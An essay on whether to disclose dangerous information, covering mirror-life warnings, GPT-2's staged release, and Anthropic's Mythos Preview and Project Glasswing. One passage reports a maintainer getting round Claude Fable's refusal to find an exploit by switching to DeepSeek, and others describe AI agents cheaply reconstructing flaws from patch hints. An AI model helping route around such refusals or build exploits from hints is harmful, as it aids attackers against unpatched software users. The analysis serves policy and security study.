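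So the claim that impressed Zawahiri, that these weapons were easy to make, was wrong. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than al-Qaeda and also failed at biological weapons. The exaggeration may have wasted some of al-Qaeda's time, though it would be unsafe to rely on terrorists staying incompetent. Leitenberg complains that terrorists keep learning from a steady stream of predictions why such weapons would be useful. He expects the predictions to continue because some people want to keep biodefense budgets high. The US government authorized $57 billion for biodefense after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, and the FBI later blamed the letters on a US Army scientist.

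### Ten minutes after the patch

In software, attackers can turn a hint into an attack much faster. Maintainers who learn of a flaw usually keep it quiet until a fix is ready, a practice called an embargo. But anyone can read the code of an open-source project, so outsiders can often see the fix while the maintainers are still discussing it.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that sharing a security patch for discussion before releasing it had become dangerous. About ten minutes after he and his colleagues shared one, his website began receiving probes for the flaw. Willison (2026), *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes him as saying that probes normally take a few days to begin, and that releasing a fix within a week or two used to be reasonable. The release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0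 released (OSEC-2026-16)* (2026), credits Sapphire Livingstone with discovering the flaw and advises users to upgrade as soon as possible.

Automated programs probe public websites for common flaws all the time, so the timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Anyone watching also had the patch, which reveals much more than a rumor does. Madhavapeddy's other finding better shows how much a hint helps. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that he could get his own AI agents to find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about." He could have used the exploit well before the public patch. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Madhavapeddy knows the code well, though, and a stranger with the same hint might have needed longer.

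An attacker who started from a hint, such as a published patch, used to have to spot the relevant change, understand it, reconstruct the original flaw and write code to exploit it. The security-training company PentesterLab (2026) explains that this took experience and hours of reading, but that an attacker can now ask a language model to explain the change in seconds and to try again if the explanation is wrong. According to an article that Willison quotes, the task also suits AI agents because it is a search in which each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and agents don't get bored.

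The value of a hint depends on how much searching costs. Suppose a program has one flaw, worth $1,000 to an attacker, that is equally likely to be in any of 2,000 places. The attacker checks one place at a time and finds the flaw, on average, after checking about half of them. A hint narrows the search to 10 places.

| Cost of checking one place | Average cost without the hint | Average cost with the hint | Attacker's choice |
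|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (a skilled person) | $200,100 | $1,100 | Never search |
| $2 (an AI agent) | $2,001 | $11 | Search only with the hint |
| $0.20 (a cheaper agent) | $200.10 | $1.10 | Search either way |

The hint is worth nothing to the attacker when each check costs $200, $989 when a check costs $2, and $199 when it costs 20 cents. So hints become more dangerous at first as searching gets cheaper. Once searching is cheap enough, attackers find the flaw without a hint, and keeping quiet protects very little.

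Some projects may already be close to that point. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the open-source program rclone, said it received about 20 reports of security flaws in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention. The people who found these problems told the maintainer, but attackers can run the same searches. Getting the standard identifier for a flaw now takes three to four weeks instead of two or three days. Willison concludes that open-source projects need new procedures because flaws are now found too quickly for the old embargoes.

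### The mirror life warning

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed parts and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would do the reverse. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that it could spread through many ecosystems. The 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, recommended that nobody create one.

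The idea was not new. James Smith, one of the 38, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people had speculated about mirror life since the 1800s and had mentioned its risks in passing. The paper added a detailed analysis and drew a great deal of attention.

The main reason for speaking was that the people most likely to create mirror bacteria were well-meaning scientists who did not know the danger. The accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* argues that reckless or malicious groups would struggle without the resources of the wider field. A public warning stops scientists and funders from helping such groups by accident, and tells the groups very little that they could use soon. (The Australian government reasoned similarly in 2001 about a worrying experiment with mousepox, a relative of smallpox. It thought publication was safer, Lewis and colleagues report, partly because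 another laboratory might otherwise repeat the work without realizing the danger.)

Adamala and colleagues also thought there was time to act, since mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments (Smith cites estimates of $500 million to $1 billion). Most of them had been skeptical at first, so they wanted critics to check the analysis. Smith argues that scientists can resume the work if the analysis turns out to be wrong, but they cannot take back knowledge once it is out.

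The warning had effects that silence could not have had. Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times that Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own work on mirror cells. According to Smith, everyone who had previously said they wanted to make mirror life now opposes it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. A forum post, *Biological risk from the mirror world*, argues that the threat is avoidable only if everyone knows about it. One reader of the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* valued having a concrete example to discuss, because secrecy about other biological dangers had left outsiders unable to judge how serious those dangers were.

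Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that some scientists doubt anyone can make a mirror organism soon. If they are right, the warning came early and may hold back useful research. Adamala and colleagues tried to limit this effect by asking for no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicines. But some researchers in the United States and China want to make such drugs by building a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, and Smith says scientists are still debating whether the benefits justify the risk.

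The opposite worry is that the warning reached the wrong people. Smith is now most concerned about malicious actors, and Zimmer noted that how to stop others remained an open question. The case for having issued the warning therefore depends heavily on the estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away. Smith says most synthetic biologists working on this expect it to take 10 to 30 years, but that George Church, another of the 38, thinks it might happen within a couple of years. If Church is right, the case is weaker, because the technical obstacles would soon be overcome.

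### When a warning is worth the attention

A government cannot prepare for every possible attack, and a terrorist cannot try every possible weapon, so both can use a warning to decide where to concentrate.

Withholding details can also delay the correction of a mistaken warning. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins could not neutralize it. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no treatment existed, but this also severely limited how many groups could develop one. Other laboratories eventually received samples and found that an existing antitoxin worked.

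Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how likely an adversary is to have the idea already. A warning that raises the chance of an attack from 10 to 20 percent is worth giving only if defenders use it to cut the expected damage from an attack by more than half. If it raises the chance from 80 to 90 percent, a cut of just over 11 percent is enough. Silence protects only against adversaries who don't yet have the idea, and it leaves defenders unprepared for the rest.

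Lewis and colleagues add that the risk of sharing information depends on who the adversaries are. A few sophisticated adversaries probably already know an easily discovered fact or will soon work it out, so sharing it does little harm. But a large group of unskilled adversaries might never discover it, and even an obvious hint can remove a real obstacle for them. AI agents make unskilled adversaries more dangerous because they can supply the skill that a hint does not.

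The argument for silence is therefore strongest when the danger is obscure, many people could exploit it with few resources, and defenders have nothing ready, as with an unpatched software flaw. Speaking is easier to justify when adversaries already know about the danger or cannot act on it for years, and defenders can do something useful in the meantime. Mirror life meets these conditions if the longer estimates are right.

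An AI developer faces this choice when its tests show that a new model can help people do something dangerous. If the model is very good at finding software flaws, attackers will learn little from hearing so, since they already use AI for this, but defenders need to know how much time they have. Anthropic treated its Claude Mythos Preview model as a warning of this kind and, as Willison noted, gave partners access so they could find and fix weaknesses first.

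A surprising result calls for more care. If a model turns out to be unexpectedly helpful with one obscure kind of attack, naming the attack could spare an adversary most of the search. The developer should first tell the government and whoever can build a defense, and publish only the general category of attack until that defense exists. If the model is already on sale, the developer should also block the dangerous use before describing it. Blocking it may not be enough, as Madhavapeddy showed when he got one model to do what another had refused to do.

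The developer should also set its publication rules before it runs the tests. If it normally publishes results for ten kinds of danger and then publishes only nine, readers will know to investigate the missing one.

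## GPT-2 and its staged release in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research lab, had to decide how much to disclose about GPT-2, a new model that worried it. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening passage for several mostly coherent paragraphs. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

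OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on February 14 and said the company would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper, sample texts and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that a few news outlets got limited access to a demo.

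### What the announcement gave away

OpenAI hid very little about what GPT-2 could do. It disclosed that it had picked the sample texts by hand, and that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did badly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. It also reported test scores, including a perplexity of 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the next word from a long passage. The previous record was 99, and people score roughly 1 to 2. Perplexity is, loosely, the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

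The announcement also showed readers how to surpass GPT-2, not only how to match it. OpenAI called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up" of its earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, pointed out that the underlying algorithm was not very new and that performance did not seem to have leveled off. A bigger model would probably do better still.

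Most of the method was public as well. OpenAI disclosed the general design, the training task and the source of the data: web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma" (net approval) points. It did not publish its training code or much detail on how it had cleaned the text. It mainly protected the finished weights, which a rival could replace with enough time and money.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many organizations would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications.

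### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but it had no schedule for further releases. In May it adopted what it called staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models one at a time, usually from smallest to largest, and studies what people do with each before deciding on the next. OpenAI could do this because it had trained GPT-2 in four sizes.

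| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a version much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | The risk was substantially lower than with the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Monitoring had found useful applications and no attempts at misuse |
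| November | 1,558 million | The text was only slightly more convincing than the 774 million version's, there was no strong evidence of misuse, and the release would help people detect GPT-2's output |

Meanwhile OpenAI gave four universities access to the larger models for research, a form of selective disclosure. Its standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to send OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Negotiating these agreements took a lot of work, and each additional partner made a leak more likely.

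Staged release has two weaknesses. Testing a small model gives little warning of a danger that appears only in a large one, though this mattered less for GPT-2, whose text became more convincing fairly gradually as the model grew. The method also depends on what other developers do, since one company's caution achieves little once another has published an equivalent model. By November others had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI finished the schedule anyway, to give the field a complete test case. The process took nine months, more than twice as long as Anthropic held back Mythos in 2026, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

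### Two students copy the model

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modeling, released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues put the training cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google supplied through a research program, and noted that slower training on less convenient machines would cost considerably less.

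They started from the code for Grover, a GPT-2-style model that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to study fake news. They changed its training task to match GPT-2's and kept nearly all of Grover's settings. To rebuild the dataset, they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes and removed near-duplicates, very short documents and anything not in English. They also removed Wikipedia, because several of the standard tests use it. They split the text into tokens, the units the model processes, with a tool that OpenAI had released with the small models.

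The researchers who copied GPT-2 could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they asked OpenAI for details several times without success. OpenAI later released a sample of the original data, which showed at least one difference, since OpenAI had kept shorter documents than they had. The copy still had similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most of the test datasets. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so this doesn't prove that the copy could write equally convincing propaganda, but it suggests that the missing details mattered little.

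A public copy of GPT-2 appeared about six months after the announcement. This is weak evidence for Wiener's claim about the value of knowing that a problem has an answer, because Gokaslan and Cohen also knew the model's design, its size and how its training data was collected, and they had another team's working code.

They were also not the first. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, described training a model of the same size and complained about the documentation for Google's software. In an *Addendum* he admitted that his model differed from OpenAI's because he lacked some of the details, and that his measurements were flawed. Among other mistakes, he had let his test data mix with his training data. Leahy planned to publish the model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He later co-founded Conjecture, the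 company with the infohazard policy.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chipmaker NVIDIA had also trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer toward a particular kind of text. But other developers copied OpenAI's caution. Grover's makers released their model in steps, the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, and the AI company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models.

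### Misuse, detection and belief

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported what OpenAI and its partners had learned from monitoring websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but the monitoring found no sign that anyone had done it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, though apparently a harmless one, because the people involved understood little about machine learning. The monitoring could reveal much less about skilled groups working for governments, which don't plan their campaigns on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

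GPT-2 could certainly be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it produced consistent propaganda for each.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed fake news written by GPT-2. They gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, had it write the rest, and picked the most readable results. Readers found the stories credible about 66 percent of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75 percent for the two largest versions, a rate statistically similar to the real article's. Without this human selection, average credibility on a ten-point scale was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story sounded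 plausible. The August release of the 774-million-parameter version had therefore already made most of GPT-2's persuasive power public, three months before the full model came out.

In laboratory tests where half the texts came from the full GPT-2, OpenAI's best automatic detector classified about 95 percent of texts correctly. That accuracy is much less useful on a real website, where most posts come from people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are genuine. OpenAI thought a usable system would need an accuracy of 99.9 percent or more, which would reduce the false flags in this example to about ten. An opponent could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further. In one of OpenAI's tests, doing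 this with Amazon reviews cut a simpler detector's accuracy to 76 percent.

### The argument over withholding

Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release achieved little because the work was "very easily replicable," according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI largely agreed by the end of the release. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that obscurity could no longer protect anyone, because the company had already described GPT-2 and released small versions, and motivated people could build the rest.

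But a spammer may not be able to do what an NVIDIA engineer finds easy, so withholding the weights could still stop people with little skill or money, at least until somebody else published an equivalent. The Gradient's article defended OpenAI's decision but admitted that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from mass-producing fake opinion, could pay for their own model. It predicted a public copy within a few months. OpenAI's policy therefore gave about half a year of protection against less capable misusers and hardly any against more capable ones.

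Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognizing their own output. The Grover team had reached a similar conclusion when its largest model identified text from Grover models with 92 percent accuracy. OpenAI's experiments partly contradict this conclusion. A detector based on RoBERTa, a Facebook model that does not generate text, did better than one based on a version of GPT-2 with the same capacity. Outsiders needed samples of GPT-2's writing, but not its weights, to build such a detector, and in May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each model size and setting.

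Cohen still had a point, because the published samples did not cover nucleus sampling, a newer way of choosing each word that produced the text most difficult to detect. Researchers who wanted to study nucleus sampling on the full model, or the effects of further training, had to become partners or wait. Withholding the weights probably delayed some useful work by a few months.

Other critics called the alarm a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." OpenAI benefited from the attention, and its explanation of the release strategy ended with an invitation to apply for a job. But a company can want publicity and still be sincerely worried. A better criticism is that OpenAI offered little evidence for the dangers it named. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, later conceded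 that the company should have run more experiments on each kind of misuse.

OpenAI replied to its critics that it was testing a norm for later models. It had called the decision an experiment from the start and said it was not sure the decision was right. Clark told MIT Technology Review that developers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, somebody had to create them. Huyen partly agreed, saying people would now see staged release as an option. In March OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, held a discussion about when researchers should publish risky work, and in June they began a joint project on the subject.

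It makes sense to practice on a model that is unlikely to do much damage, but a warning about a fairly weak model can make people less likely to believe the next warning.

### Would saying nothing have bought more time?

OpenAI could have kept GPT-2 entirely secret, but by early 2019 rivals already had good reason to expect that larger models would work. The first GPT, published in June 2018, had 117 million parameters. Four months later, Google published BERT, which had up to 340 million, though it is better suited to analyzing text than to writing it. OpenAI noted that others had published the hypothesis that more data and computing power would keep improving such models.

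Trying was also cheap. The earlier calculation of when a rival should enter can be repeated with Gokaslan and Cohen's $50,000 as the cost. If a team has a 60 percent chance of succeeding when the approach is sound, and success is worth $1 million to it, it should try as long as it sees at least a one in twelve chance that the approach is sound. Only the $50,000 is a real figure. After BERT, few well-funded language researchers can have put the chance lower than one in twelve.

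The dates are harder to interpret. Grover appeared in May 2019 and NVIDIA's model in August, so other teams were clearly able to build at this scale. But both models followed GPT-2's design, and the announcement may have prompted them. Solaiman and colleagues reported that before the announcement, OpenAI was unsure whether other labs would build something similar, or how soon. Even afterward, OpenAI mostly could not find out how far replication efforts had progressed.

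Concealing GPT-2 would have removed one motive for copying it, because nobody would have set out to copy a model they had never heard of. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, suspects that the slow release encouraged people to build open versions to "prove us wrong," and that fewer would have bothered if OpenAI had published everything. Gokaslan and Cohen fit this description, since they subtitled their article *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. My best guess is that concealment would have delayed a free public model of this size by some months, and laboratories like NVIDIA's by less.

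That delay would have had little benefit. By Clark's account, every misuse OpenAI predicted eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. Silence would also have prevented the surveys of readers, the detection research and the partnerships, all of which depended on people knowing about GPT-2.

OpenAI could also have published the sample texts without revealing the model's size or how it had chosen the data. This would have warned the public just as well without telling rivals that a familiar design had improved this much through scale alone, the most useful thing they could learn from the announcement. Experts might have guessed it anyway, but they would have had less reason to act on the guess.

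### Later judgments

In 2024, Clark, by then at Anthropic, concluded that OpenAI had been right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about their timing and severity. He thought he and his colleagues had imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, although very few organizations had comparable skills. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. In his view, the most disruptive use by then was mass-producing low-quality text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

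Clark also doubted that controlling GPT-2 could have worked for long. He estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later. By May 2024, the smallest version took 90 minutes and $20 to train (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Falling costs rule out permanent control, but they are a weaker objection to a delay of a few months, which is all that OpenAI attempted. Clark still supported one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they spread.

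In March 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution," which it attributed to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, wrote that none of the caution rested on that belief. He said that releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons along the way was an early form of the gradual deployment OpenAI now favors. Nolan reports that Brundage worried the company was setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify holding a model back.

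The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. It cited the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam to justify the decision, and did not mention a sudden leap to human-level AI. Clark did describe the release that year as practice for handling human-level AI, but practicing early is sensible whether such a system arrives suddenly or gradually.

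## Two models Anthropic held back

Anthropic has twice built a model that it chose not to sell right away. In 2022 it had a working chatbot, Claude, and said little about it. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it in great detail, including its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but let only about 50 organizations use it. OpenAI had earlier announced GPT-2 and withheld it, although that model's dangers were mostly hypothetical at the time.

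### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company generally did not publish work that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It was careful even about demonstrating what its best models could do. It worried that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy AI systems they cannot trust.

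Specialists could guess that Anthropic had an assistant like Claude, because in April 2022 it published research on training a chat assistant with human feedback. But the public couldn't try Claude, and few outsiders could tell how good it was.

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to anyone who opened an account. Rivals learned little about how to build a chatbot. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, since 2020, and it trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method it had published early in 2022, in which people rate a model's answers to teach it to follow instructions. Rivals learned more about the demand for a chatbot, because a million people signed up within five days.

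Google had demonstrated a comparable system, LaMDA, in May 2021, so it did not need ChatGPT to prove that a chatbot was possible. It had not opened LaMDA to the general public, partly because false or offensive answers could damage its reputation. ChatGPT mainly raised the payoff in the earlier calculation of when a rival should enter. With the same $100 million cost and 60 percent chance of success, a company that is certain the project is feasible stays out if it thinks success would earn only $150 million, but enters if a competitor's launch convinces it that success would earn $500 million.

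Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The company announced a chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bard's first advertisement contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

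Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, about a year after training the first version. The company explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so releasing Claude would do less to advance the field.

### Restraint as a signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed this delay in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper is about how governments and companies can make others believe what they say about their plans for AI. Its answer is costly signals, meaning statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it doesn't follow through. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish four kinds:

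- tying hands, or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models
- sunk costs, which the sender pays from the start, for example by building test facilities
- installment costs, which the sender keeps paying in the future, for example by continuing to account for the AI chips in its data centers
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover later, depending on what it does

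They counted Claude's delay as an installment cost. While Anthropic waited, it went without the customers and publicity a release would have brought. They thought this showed the company was willing to avoid the kind of frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off.

However, a company cannot get credit for holding back a model that it hides completely. In the summer of 2022, Google and OpenAI could not have found Anthropic's restraint reassuring unless they knew it had a good model to hold back. Anthropic explained its decision publicly in March 2023, when it was already deploying Claude. By then the explanation could improve Anthropic's reputation, but it was too late to calm the race that ChatGPT had started. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner acknowledge a general tension between being open enough to send a signal and protecting privacy and security.

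Critics also object that one company's restraint changes little once another sells the same capability. If Anthropic could have released Claude in early summer 2022, its decision delayed the public chatbot race by about half a year at most. The delay may have been even shorter, because rumors that Anthropic was building a chatbot reportedly spread inside OpenAI that fall and made its leaders eager to release one first. If so, waiting put Anthropic at a disadvantage while news of its model still sped up a rival. Half a year could still have helped if governments and the public had used it to prepare, but they did not know there was anything to prepare for.

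### The leak and the announcement

The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. Its blog software made uploaded files public by default. In one of the files, a draft blog post, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that similar models would soon let attackers outpace defenders. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

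The draft already had headings and a publication date, so the leak probably came only slightly before the planned announcement. Rivals also got a hint of Anthropic's direction, since Anthropic described the new model as larger than Opus, its largest until then. If Anthropic had wanted to hide Mythos for a year, one wrong setting would have exposed it.

The official announcement came 12 days later, on April 7. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks." Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never published one for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

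Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

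Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview exploiting software flaws than about it finding them. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to run an attacker's program on someone else's computer. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to carry an attack all the way from a flaw to a complete chain of exploits. In one Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

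Tests by the British government supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

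### How soon rivals caught up

On April 30, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. It was also the second model to complete the simulated corporate attack.

The comparison overstated GPT-5.5's performance relative to Mythos Preview, however. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Some tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index, on which the stronger Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 was two to three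 months ahead. That puts OpenAI four or five months behind, but this estimate is very uncertain because the 90 percent range for Mythos Preview alone runs from 3 to 13 months.

By November OpenAI had probably passed the original Mythos Preview by a wide margin. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Mythos Preview had scored 29.2 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3 percent for Anthropic's newest model, though it notes that the two companies' scores come from different tasks. Anthropic's April lead therefore lasted between a few weeks and about seven months, depending on the test. Anthropic was still ahead in November because it had kept improving its models.

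There is less evidence about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small ones could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw when given the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program, just as a hint makes an attacker's search easier. In June, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI, could reproduce a simple exploit that had alarmed the US government. Neither result shows that an open-weight model could build difficult exploits as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

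The announcement can hardly have helped OpenAI catch up by April 30, because developing a model like GPT-5.5 takes much longer than three weeks. OpenAI was also already developing models with strong cyber capabilities. In February it had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high capability" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. In the entry calculation, OpenAI was therefore a rival that would have entered anyway.

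The capability was also hard to keep from others because of how it arose. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change complex software. The AI Security Institute drew a similar conclusion from GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If hacking skill comes with better programming, any company that builds a better programming model will get it, whether or not the company knows that Anthropic already has it.

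Attackers didn't need the announcement to get the idea either, because they were already using weaker models. Anthropic had previously caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into roughly 30 organizations. Mythos was therefore unlikely to be an attention hazard.

### What defenders fixed

Some repairs came before the announcement. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced what appeared to be the fix to March 25, the day before the leak.

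On May 22, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and at almost every step between discovery and repair, some of the serious flaws did not advance to the next.

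| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview estimated them to be this serious | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked them | 1,752 |
| The check showed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The check also confirmed the severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers had released a patch | 75 |

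Anthropic reported 175 of the 530 flaws without checking them first, because some maintainers preferred to see reports right away. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures from its dashboard reproduced by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, put the share patched at roughly 6 percent.

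These early figures understate what the program will achieve, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and only 45 had passed since the announcement. Anthropic may also have missed patches released without public notice. But it admitted that the low number reflected a real problem. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes maintainers who were already angry about a flood of AI-written reports, and bug bounty programs that had shut down or had banned such reports.

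Jacob Aron, a journalist quoted in Risky Bulletin, concluded that if patching is the bottleneck, "we're becoming less secure." A flaw does not become more dangerous when Anthropic finds it, as long as nobody else sees what Anthropic found. But Anthropic, which had exposed 3,000 files through a wrong setting, now had a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws in the world's software. That list would be far more useful to an attacker than the news that Mythos existed.

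Business customers also used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this patching went faster mainly because the companies were fixing their own code. Many defenders, then, were short of people to make repairs, and exclusive access to a better model would not have solved that.

### Marketing or necessity

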